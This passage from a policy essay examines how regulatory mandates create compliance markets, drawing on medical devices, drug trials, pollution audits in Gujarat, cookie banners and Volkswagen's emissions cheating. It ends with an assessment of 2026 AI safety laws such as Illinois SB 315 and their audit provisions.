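| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

The entry figures come from FDA submissions for the first group and from patents for the second. The effect on invention is large, and it looks convincing because the two sets of devices had followed similar trends for a decade before the change. The 600% increase is from a low base, from one new company every ten years to about seven. The least experienced companies increased their submissions most, which suggests that the old rules had favoured companies that already knew how to get through them.

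The safety results are harder to interpret. Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen after devices moved from Class III to Class II. Fiedler, discussing an earlier draft in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, called the results on harm for these devices mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA also chose device types that it already thought safe enough for lighter rules, so the same change could be dangerous for other types.

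Devices became safer with less regulation, which Rogers attributes to companies becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s, a company with a Class II device could often defend itself in court by pointing to the FDA's clearance, but it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Large companies, which have the most to lose in court, improved safety more than small ones. In a 2015 round of deregulation, companies had no such defence to lose, and safety did not change. Legal liability therefore seems to have replaced the FDA's review, at least for companies rich enough to pay damages.

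Rogers also found that lighter rules tended to go with more serious harm for newer device types and less for older ones. The estimated effect changed from more harm to less at about 30 years on the market for moves from Class III to II, and at 63 years for moves from Class II to I. The 30-year figure is very rough because the main analysis of that group had only 12 cases. But the pattern makes sense, because testing before sale is most valuable when nobody yet knows how a product fails.

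### Testers paid by the company they test

Like Industrial Bio-Test, a CRO depends for its income on the companies whose products it tests. Rodwin argues in *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs* (2012) that hiring an outside tester does little to remove bias, because the drug company chooses the tester, pays it and receives its results. The tester does not report separately to the FDA. A company can also bias a trial without fraud, for example through the trial's design.

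Fanaroff is less worried about the move from universities to CROs. Universities once had an advantage because people trusted their results more, but he thinks this mattered less as the FDA got better at auditing trials. The Anturane case supports him up to a point. The FDA caught the problem because it examined individual deaths instead of relying on the published result, and it had the power to reject the claim. Industrial Bio-Test got away with fraud until someone checked its records.

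The United States has mainly relied on such oversight, and since 2007 it has also required companies to register trials publicly. Registration makes it harder to hide a bad result, but only if companies comply. Rodwin cites a study finding that companies and researchers reported fewer than one in eight completed drug studies on time. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s also wanted the government to certify researchers, but it never did.

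Rodwin would prefer the government, rather than the drug company, to select an independent organisation to design and run each trial. In most versions of the proposal, the company would still pay. Researchers tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in India from 2009 to 2011. Reformers have proposed government selection of drug testers for more than half a century, and the industry has opposed it.

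## Do regulated firms gain, or only their suppliers?

The 1962 drug law brought business to contract research organisations but made each new drug more expensive for the companies that hired them. Under the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, regulated companies may end up more profitable than they were before the rule. Economists have tested the hypothesis mostly on pollution rules. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis* covers 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025.

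### Pollution as waste

Porter made the claim in a short magazine essay in 1991, then defended it at length in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), written with the management scholar Claas van der Linde. They argue that pollution is usually a sign of waste. A factory that lets solvent evaporate has paid for solvent it did not use. A rule against the emissions makes managers look at the loss, and they may find a change that saves more than it costs. Porter and van der Linde call such savings "innovation offsets" and distinguish them from inventions that only make pollution control cheaper. A cheaper filter lowers the cost of complying, but the company would still have been better off without the rule.

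Most of Porter and van der Linde's evidence comes from individual companies. Dow Chemical had to close ponds in which it evaporated wastewater. It spent $250,000 redesigning the process to work without them and saved $2.4 million a year. The electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but the replacement cost less to use and improved the product. Porter and van der Linde also cite a study of 181 waste-reducing changes at 29 chemical plants, only one of which raised costs. But the plants chose these changes, most often because waste disposal was expensive, so it is not surprising that so few raised costs.

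Porter and van der Linde do not claim that every strict rule pays for itself. They want the government to set the required result and let industry choose the method, to reward continuing improvement, and to leave as little uncertainty as possible. They also prefer strict rules to lax ones, because a company can meet a lax rule by adding equipment at the end of its process, while a strict rule may force it to redesign the process.

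A redesign of this kind can save a regulated firm money while reducing its suppliers' sales. One plant belonging to the manufacturer 3M spent $60,000 replacing a solvent-based coating with a water-based one, and so did not have to buy $180,000 of pollution control equipment. Some of Porter and van der Linde's other winners are suppliers, though. Scandinavian paper producers adopted cleaner processes early, and Kamyr and Sunds, which made their bleaching equipment, then sold it abroad.

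### Would firms leave the money lying there?

Dow's redesign returned nearly ten times its cost every year, yet Dow waited for a regulator before making it. Economists often say that firms would already have taken such profitable opportunities. In *Tightening Environmental Standards*, Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) argue that cases like Dow's are exceptions and that offsets are tiny compared with the cost of pollution control.

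The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarises the evidence from Palmer and her colleagues. Hundreds of thousands of American firms faced environmental rules, so Porter was bound to find some that had gained. They asked Dow and three other companies that Porter had used as examples, and officials at each described environmental protection as a significant net cost. Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, and the official estimate of the offsetting savings was under $2 billion.

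Porter and van der Linde reply that such figures exaggerate the cost, because companies report what they spent on a filter but not the better yield from a redesigned process. Forecasts made before a rule takes effect are often too high as well. Paper mills in one study paid $4.00 to $5.50 a ton to comply with a rule that the industry had expected to cost $16.40. This is a good reason to distrust industry forecasts, but the mills still had to pay to comply. The country as a whole would have broken even in 1992 only if the offsets had been more than fifty times the official estimate.

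Researchers at Resources for the Future, the Washington institute where Palmer and her co-authors worked, had raised two further objections. Regulators know less about a factory than its managers do, so they are unlikely to spot profits the managers have missed. And if strict rules made companies more competitive, industries would ask for them more often.

Porter also argues that a rule can work by making managers look for savings themselves, even if regulators don't know where the savings are. In the EPA's voluntary Green Lights programme, companies agreed to review their electricity use and received advice. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects they reported paid for themselves within two years, so these companies had been overlooking easy savings. Ambec and colleagues describe a similar Canadian scheme that gave small companies workshops and a consultant, and all of its first 187 projects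 were profitable. If advice is enough to reveal the savings, they are a weak argument for a mandate.

### How a rule could raise profits

Theorists have since worked out several conditions under which a company could gain from a rule. One is that the manager puts things off. Suppose a redesign would cost $1 million in disruption this year and save $1.5 million next year, but the manager gives next year's money half the weight of this year's. The saving then feels like $750,000, so the manager postpones the redesign, and will do the same every year. A legal deadline would make the company $500,000 better off. In another model, managers exaggerate the cost of new technology to keep part of the budget for themselves, and a rule requiring the company to adopt the technology makes this harder.

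Companies with perfectly rational managers may also do too little research, because competitors copy the results. Suppose each of two companies could spend $10 million on research that would be worth $7 million to itself and $7 million to its rival. Neither will do it alone, because it would lose $3 million. If a rule makes both do it, each receives $14 million in benefits, for a net gain of $4 million. (The numbers in both examples are illustrative.) The Resources for the Future researchers accept that copying discourages research, but point out that foreign companies can copy too, so the rule may not give domestic companies an edge. They think a research subsidy would be a more direct remedy.

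A country might also gain by regulating before others do. Its companies learn to make clean products first and can export them once other countries adopt similar rules. Porter and van der Linde give the example of Cummins, an American company that developed cleaner diesel engines for its home market and then won customers abroad. They admit this works only if other countries follow. American firms became experts at cleaning up abandoned toxic waste sites, but that expertise has little export value if no other country requires the same cleanup.

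None of these models shows how often the conditions hold. The economist David Popp has suggested that case studies and national averages give such different impressions because the returns to research are very uneven. A few projects may save more than the rule costs, even though the average project does not.

### More research, but more inventions?

The weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation stimulates innovation, has the most support. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, used data on American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to about 1990. In simplified form, their model is

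log(research spending) = *a* × log(value added) + *b* × log(government-funded research) + *c* × log(last year's pollution control spending) + adjustments for the industry and the year.

Some industries, such as chemicals, may always do a lot of research and also pollute a lot, so the model adjusts for each industry by comparing it with itself over time. The estimate of *c* was about 0.15, so an industry whose pollution control spending rose by 10% went on to spend about 1.5% more on research. But Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence that these industries also obtained more patents.

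The study counted patents of every kind, so a rise in environmental patents could have been hidden by changes in the rest. It also had to rely on a system that sorts patents by technology instead of by the inventor's industry. If a carmaker invented a digital controller for fuel injectors, the system would probably credit the electronics industry. When an invention is built into a machine, the system may credit either the industry that makes the machine or the one that uses it. If suppliers did much of the inventing, the study could easily have missed it.

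Ambec and colleagues list seven other studies that looked only at environmental innovation, and all of them found more of it under stricter regulation. The patents on car emission control and scrubbers fit this pattern, at least around the time of new laws. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 58 papers from around the world, found that environmental regulation increased green innovation overall, though results varied by type of country and by whether researchers had studied firms or larger units.

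This supports the weak version fairly strongly, but companies may have paid for some of the green research by cutting other work. One study of American paper mills found that strict rules shifted investment from productivity to pollution control. Jaffe and Palmer found that total research spending rose, which suggests that companies did not simply move money from other research. Their result does not show whether the extra research was worth the money.

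### Which rules do better?

The narrow version favours rules that let firms choose their method. Zhang and colleagues say their results support it, but they also found that "command and control" regulation was the most consistent and effective at driving green innovation. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the narrow version requires flexible rules to do better than rigid ones. The conflict may arise partly because economists often use "command and control" for any direct order, which groups performance standards with design standards, although Porter and van der Linde think performance standards are much better for innovation.

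Analyses of a single survey have also produced mixed results. In 2003 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked managers of manufacturing sites about the environmental rules they faced. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2007) describes two earlier analyses. One found that no particular type of rule had a distinct effect on environmental research. The other found some evidence that environmental taxes encouraged research and that technology standards discouraged it. The paper's own analysis favoured performance standards over technology standards.

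Sweden's experience favours taxes. The country introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1992, and a study of 114 combustion plants found that they cut emissions greatly at little or no cost. American permit trading for sulphur lowered the cost of compliance but, as the scrubber patents showed, did not increase the number of inventions. On balance, taxes and performance standards seem to give regulated firms more reason to innovate than design standards do, but the advantage is not large or reliable enough to show up in every study.

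Many American rules require the "best available technology", and Porter and van der Linde think this wording almost guarantees that nobody will innovate. But Ambec and Barla point to a theory in which the same wording leads equipment makers to compete in research, because the maker of the best device can expect regulators to require it. If so, a rule could encourage suppliers to do research even while it discourages polluters from doing it.

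### Do the savings cover the cost?

Lanoie and colleagues used the OECD survey to follow the whole of Porter's argument, from regulation to innovation to business results. They had answers from about 4,200 sites in seven countries. The total effect of a stricter rule on a firm's results has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of the rule on innovation × effect of innovation on results).

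The strong version is true only if regulation's total effect on firms' business results is positive. Sites under stricter regulation did more environmental research, and the innovation that regulation prompted improved business results. But regulation's direct effect was negative and larger, so the firms lost overall, though by less than the direct effect alone would suggest. The 2007 draft called this evidence "qualified support" for the strong version. Ambec and colleagues, two of whom had co-written that draft, later reported the net loss plainly.

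The survey relied on managers to judge how strict their rules were, and managers whose businesses were struggling may have been more inclined to call the rules harsh. Only about a quarter of the sites replied, with France lowest at 9%. The survey also covered a single point in time, so it could miss benefits that Porter expects to take years.

An earlier study led by Lanoie, covering 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, allowed for that delay. It found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, raised it slightly in the second, and had more than made up the loss by the fourth. But Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024) note in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* that the result held only for the less polluting industries. This fits poorly with Porter's argument, because if pollution is waste, the dirtiest industries should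 have the most to save.

Industry averages can also hide differences between firms that gain and firms that lose. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* uses more than a million yearly observations of firms in 11 countries from 2000 to 2009. After environmental policy became stricter, productivity growth rose in the most productive fifth of firms and fell in the least productive half. At the industry level, productivity growth rose in countries near the technological frontier and did not fall significantly anywhere. The paper attributes this to the weakest firms closing or shrinking and better ones taking over their business. An industry can therefore become more productive because a rule has driven out some of its firms.

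The broadest summary is *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), a meta-analysis of 103 publications with more than 2,000 estimates of how regulation affects productivity or competitiveness. The estimates varied widely, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of plants, firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version. The results are at least as good evidence that the effects are usually too small or too varied for these studies to detect.

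Some of that uncertainty comes from poor measures of strictness. Researchers often use compliance spending, as in the car patent studies. This makes a rule look lax when companies find a cheap way to meet it, as they did in Porter's best cases. An old plant may also spend more than a new one under the same rule. The OECD study avoided these problems by using an index of the policies themselves, but the index doesn't measure whether governments enforce them.

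Publication bias may distort the results too. If researchers and journals prefer clear findings, a meta-analysis of published papers will make effects look larger than they are. This is a greater concern for Zhang and colleagues' positive result than for Cohen and Tubb's, since so many of the estimates Cohen and Tubb collected were published despite being statistically insignificant. Lah and Kotnik's *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (2025) reviewed the 84 most cited papers from 2016 to 2022. Selecting papers by citations could add to the bias, because striking results tend to be cited more.

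### When suppliers gain and their customers lose

A supplier industry can thrive while the firms it serves lose money. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a new rule makes each of 100 factories rent a filter for $1 million a year. Each filter costs its maker $700,000 a year to provide. The rule also prompts each factory to review its process, and the review saves the factory $300,000 a year. Later, other countries copy the rule, and the filter makers rent out 200 more filters there on the same terms.

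| Yearly gain or loss, $ million | Factories | Filter makers | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for domestic factories | −100 | +30 | −70 |
| Savings from the process review | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| **Total before exports** | **−70** | **+30** | **−40** |
| Filters for foreign factories | 0 | +60 | +60 |
| **Total with exports** | **−70** | **+90** | **+20** |

The filter makers take in $300 million a year. The factories have found some savings but are still $70 million a year worse off, unless they can pass some of the loss on to their customers. The strong version would therefore fail in a study of the factories but hold in a study of the whole country. The table leaves out the value of cleaner air, which could justify the rule even without exports.

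Jaffe and Palmer mention a version of Porter's claim in which a government could give its own environmental technology industry a lead by regulating early, even if no firm had been overlooking profits. Supplier exports might help explain why Cohen and Tubb found more positive results for countries than for firms, although the closure of weak firms could produce the same difference.

There is some direct evidence that suppliers gain. Fabrizi and colleagues describe a study of European Union exports which found that environmental policy promoted exports of environmental goods and did not appear to harm manufacturing exports overall. Their own study of OECD countries from 1990 to 2020 found that stricter policy increased both innovation and exports, especially in countries that polluted more. But a country's exports include goods from both polluters and suppliers, so the total does not show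 which group gained, and higher exports need not mean higher profits.

Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, also used country-level data and found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones. They used each country's past carbon dioxide emissions to separate the effect of taxes from other influences. This may not have worked well, because past emissions also reflect how much heavy industry a country has, which could affect productivity directly.

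Studies of firms have the opposite weakness. They usually relate a firm's results to the rules it must follow, so they can't count what its suppliers earn. Some suppliers may also be in the comparison group. A filter maker that pollutes very little looks like a lightly regulated firm, and its success makes the regulated firms look worse by comparison.

### Does safety pay in the same way?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pollution, and Porter's main argument depends on pollution being wasted material. A chemical plant that captures a leaking solvent can use it again. A carmaker gains nothing when an airbag saves a driver, unless buyers will pay more for the car or the company avoids a lawsuit. A drug company that runs a proper trial may learn that its product does not work, which is valuable to patients but expensive for the company.

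The catalytic converter's fuel savings only recovered efficiency that carmakers had given up to meet earlier emission limits, and without any limits cars would not have needed the converter. Even these savings were therefore not quite the kind of gain Porter describes.

Porter and van der Linde count safer products and workplaces among the possible offsets. Safety could pay for itself where accidents stop production, or where customers can see the difference and will pay for it, as many car buyers apparently did with airbags around 1990. A firm can recover little of the cost where customers cannot judge safety and the harm falls on other people. The results for pollution rules, already discouraging for the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, therefore probably overstate the chance that a safety mandate will make regulated firms richer.

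## When does a mandate buy paperwork instead of safety?

A firm that expects to lose money on a safety rule has reason to comply as cheaply as it can. That does little harm when the cheapest way to comply is a working catalytic converter or scrubber. But many rules require proof, such as a test result or an audit report, and the cheapest proof may be worthless as evidence of safety. A compliance market is a market in such proof, whether or not safety improves.

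Markets for paperwork form most easily when the buyer wants a pass at the lowest price, chooses and pays the seller, and sends the regulator only the certificate. Auditors who measure carefully have higher costs and sometimes bring the client bad news, so they lose business to less careful ones. A factory may know that its auditor is careless and prefer that, unlike patients, who want a good pill even if they can't judge one.

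### When does honesty pay?

An auditor that cares only about money will report honestly if

*q* × *L* > *s* + *R*,

where *q* is the chance that someone catches a false report, *L* is what the auditor would then lose, *s* is the cost it saves by not measuring properly, and *R* is the value of the business that an honest bad report would drive away.

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor saves $500 by skipping the measurements, would lose $1,500 of future work (*R*) by upsetting the client, and would lose a licence worth $20,000 if caught lying. The auditor then does better financially by being honest only if the chance of being caught is above (500 + 1,500)/20,000, or 10%. If the regulator assigns the auditor, the client can't take its business elsewhere, so *R* is zero and the threshold falls to 2.5%. Higher pay lowers the threshold further by making the licence worth more, but no level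 of pay is enough if nobody ever checks.

An auditor with a reputation for honesty might charge more, at least where investors or customers rely on its reports. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) doubt that reputation is enough. They cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Contract research organisations depend on drug companies in much the same way.

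### Gujarat's pollution audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up an audit scheme because inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas. The auditor sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

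Nobody trusted the results, and the Board reviewed the reports mostly as a formality. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one.

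| | Ordinary audits | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

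Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how often ordinary auditors misreported. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant had complied.

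The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that incentives, more than the auditors' skill or character, had caused the false reports.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

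The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The Board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to clean up than they gave plants slightly over the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. A few plants under the old system had extreme readings, and capping those readings reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which ones mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per plant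 and produced $7,300 in benefits.

The Board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit organisation that had supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors so that neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' critical article on those rules, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, argues that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Even a good design may weaken with time, as Duflo and colleagues measured only two years and warn that the people doing the rechecks could start colluding with the auditors.

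### The cookie banner industry

European privacy law created a market for software that manages website visitors' consent. Since a 2009 amendment, websites have needed consent to store cookies that they don't strictly need, such as those that let advertisers track people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable from May 2018, tightened the wording on consent and added fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Many websites then turned to consent-management platforms, software companies that supply the consent banner, record the visitor's answer and pass it to advertisers.

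*Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2020) tracked six consent management platforms through 161 million automated page visits. Their share of the 10,000 most popular websites rose from under 1% in February 2018 to almost 10% in September 2020. Adoption jumped when the GDPR and a similar Californian law took effect, but not when regulators issued fines, including France's €50 million fine against Google in 2019. Suppliers gained customers because websites feared enforcement, even though regulators enforced little in those years.

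*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) checked 680 popular British websites that used the five largest cookie-consent platforms against three minimum legal conditions. Visitors had to agree by a clear action, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and optional boxes had to start unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and about a third counted actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent.

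Four of the five suppliers had at least a few customers whose banners met the conditions, so these suppliers knew how to build one. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether the other websites had chosen bad settings themselves or suppliers had encouraged them. Hils and colleagues found that TrustArc, one of the suppliers, had an instant reject button on its own website, but only 7% of its customers' sites had one. On the Forbes website, which used TrustArc's software, a visitor could accept cookies immediately but needed at least seven clicks and 34 seconds to refuse them.

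Many websites had a financial reason to prefer such designs, because they earn more from advertising when visitors agree to tracking. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22–23 percentage points. Hils and colleagues tested a banner on a working website and found a smaller rise, from 83% to 90%. Their test is more realistic, though the site attracted technical visitors who cared more about privacy than most people.

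Woods and Böhme (2020), in *The Commodification of Consent*, add that some platforms let many firms rely on consent that a visitor gave on one website. This turned a legal protection for users into an asset that firms could trade. Like Gujarat's plants, many website operators wanted a cheap pass, but they also wanted it to defeat the purpose of the rule, which is worse.

The banners did some good. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 popular websites that found the platforms reduced tracking, although 90% of the sites still used cookies that could identify visitors.

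### Have the banners improved?

*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) examined 254,148 websites in 31 countries. Two-thirds of the sites showed a banner, and 15% of those banners met a minimal legal test. The 15% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 11.8%, because the new test also covered how visible the buttons were and whether visitors could make detailed choices.

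Reject buttons seem to have become more common. In the 2020 study, 12.6% of the British sites let visitors refuse cookies in as few clicks as it took to accept them. In the 2025 study, 42% of British banners had a reject option on the first screen. The newer study covered many more suppliers and counted "accept only necessary cookies" as a refusal, which may explain part of the difference, but the increase is probably real. Regulators had pushed for this change. *Cookiescanner* (2023) notes that Google was fined €150 million for hiding the reject option behind the first screen.

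Across countries, however, Nouwens and colleagues found no link between fines and compliance, and official guidance went with an increase of only 2.8 percentage points. They warn that no complete list of fines exists, so this is a weak test of whether fines work. The choice of supplier mattered far more:

| Supplier | Share of its banners that passed |
|---|---|
| Shopify | 65% |
| OneTrust | 41% |
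| Usercentrics (market leader) | 17% |
| CookieYes | 8% |
| Osano | 4% |

Careful website owners may choose careful suppliers, so the software may not cause all of these differences. But three companies hold about 37% of the market, so a regulator could probably improve more banners by inspecting those companies' default settings than by pursuing websites one at a time.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that research on manipulative consent banners influenced the EU's Digital Services Act, which restricts such designs, but did not lead to reform of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring banners to offer one-click refusal and letting people set their preferences once in their browser. The browser setting could make privacy easier to protect while removing much of the demand for banners.

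### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who reported false readings, Volkswagen cheated on a test whose readings were correct. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn. The software ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where emissions reached up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

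Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving cars fitted with portable instruments around California. The same Volkswagens then passed tests in a Californian regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. It pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017.

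When a test is fixed and published, a carmaker can pass it without secret software by designing the emissions controls to work well only under test conditions. After the scandal, government tests in several European countries found that many other companies' diesels also emitted several times the laboratory limit on the road. Some carmakers had reduced the controls in weather colder than the laboratory, and said they did so to protect the engine.

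A week after announcing Volkswagen's violation, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict. The EU, which had been preparing a road test before the scandal, required it for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test, partly because portable instruments are less precise. A 2018 EU law required national authorities to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered. It also let the European Commission test cars itself and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car.

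Diesels that passed the new road test have emitted far less nitrogen oxide in real traffic than earlier models. But European carmakers can still choose which country's authority they pay to approve a model, so they keep some control over the examiner.

The drawback of unpredictable tests is that two cars with the same controls may get different results. In 1972 an American court rejected the first airbag test, partly because a laboratory could not repeat it reliably. A reasonable compromise is to publish the limit and the range of conditions, but keep the exact test secret until the day of the test. Firms then know what they have to achieve, but can't design a product for a single set of conditions.

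### What did the better mandates have?

Some mandates improved products even though the regulated firm paid for the equipment or the test. The main differences between these mandates and the ones that failed were who could check the result, whether a better product benefited the buyer, and what happened to a firm that fell short.

| Mandate | Did a better product pay the buyer? | Who checked the result? | What if it fell short? |
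|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic converters | Yes, through fuel savings | The regulator, in a laboratory | The carmaker could not sell the car |
| Scrubbers under permit trading | Yes, through spare permits | The regulator, using chimney readings | The plant needed more permits |
| Drug trials | Only if the drug worked | The FDA, using patient records | The FDA could refuse the drug |
| Gujarat's ordinary audits | No | Almost nobody | Usually little, because the Board distrusted the reports |
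| Cookie banners | No, refusals cost advertising revenue | Anyone could, but regulators seldom did | Usually nothing |

Whether a failed check has consequences seems to matter most. A drug company can lose a product because of a careful trial, yet trials improved because the FDA could examine the records and refuse approval. Being easy to check is not enough, since some cookie banners have no reject button even though anyone can see that it is missing. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools but sets no pass mark, so a bad result need not stop anyone from using the tool.

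Volkswagen is a harder case because its regulators measured the right pollutant and could ban the cars. Their test failed because it covered too few conditions, and the company gained from letting its cars pollute more outside them. Regulators therefore have to update their checks as firms learn new ways to pass them. Once software controlled the engine, carmakers could make a car recognise a test far more easily than they could in the 1970s.

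### The case for requiring paperwork

A regulator can't sensibly set a limit on something nobody knows how to measure. Requiring firms to test their products and keep records may be the best available first step, because it produces data and trains people to collect it. The regulator can then use both to write a performance standard.

The best evidence for this defence also comes from Gujarat. The state introduced monitors that continuously reported plants' particle emissions to the regulator. In Surat, researchers and officials took 344 factories that already had monitors and randomly put half of them into a permit market. J-PAL reports that those factories emitted 20–30% less than the ones that stayed under the ordinary rules. The market depended on the monitors, because officials needed each factory's emissions to work out how many permits it needed. But the factories outside the market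 had monitors too, so measurement alone did not produce the reduction.

The FDA learned to define a good trial partly by reviewing bad ones, and privacy regulators may eventually learn from cookie banners in a similar way. Hils and colleagues argue that standard banners would let regulators audit privacy practices on a large scale, because the same program can inspect thousands of sites that use the same software. The 2025 survey relied partly on such shared code to identify suppliers. The industry often sold poor compliance, but its shared software made the extent of the problem easier to measure.

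However, later standards can build only on accurate records. Gujarat had collected audit reports for thirteen years when the experiment began, but the Board considered them useless for enforcement. Random rechecks from the start would have cost more, but they could have given the state years of usable pollution data.

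## What do AI rules now require companies to buy?

The AI rules of 2026 mostly require companies to write documents, run tests and, in a few cases, hire an outside auditor. Few set a safety level that an AI system must reach. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but those audits do not start until 2028.

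| Rule | What must a company buy or build? | When? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit, a published safety plan, incident reports | Plan and audits from January 2028, most other duties from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing (the laws regulate auditors) | Criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | None for developers |
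| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing (the act orders a study) | Report due November 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, plus tests and risk controls for the most capable models | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, records and a formal check | December 2027 or August 2028 | The same |
| White House Accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and controls, all promised voluntarily | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
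| New York City Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit of hiring tools | July 2023 | $1,500 per violation |

### Illinois: an audit every year

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the act lists, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

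From the same date, the developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require them to be read on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

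The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are. It does not have to establish whether the model is safe. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and it can change its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that set loose thresholds and kept to them could therefore get a good report even if its model was dangerous. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own plan, which gives the developer a reason to promise little.

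These independence rules are better than nothing, but they include none of the reforms that the Gujarat experiment tested. The developer still picks the auditor and negotiates the price. Nobody has to repeat a sample of the audits, and auditors earn no more for being accurate.

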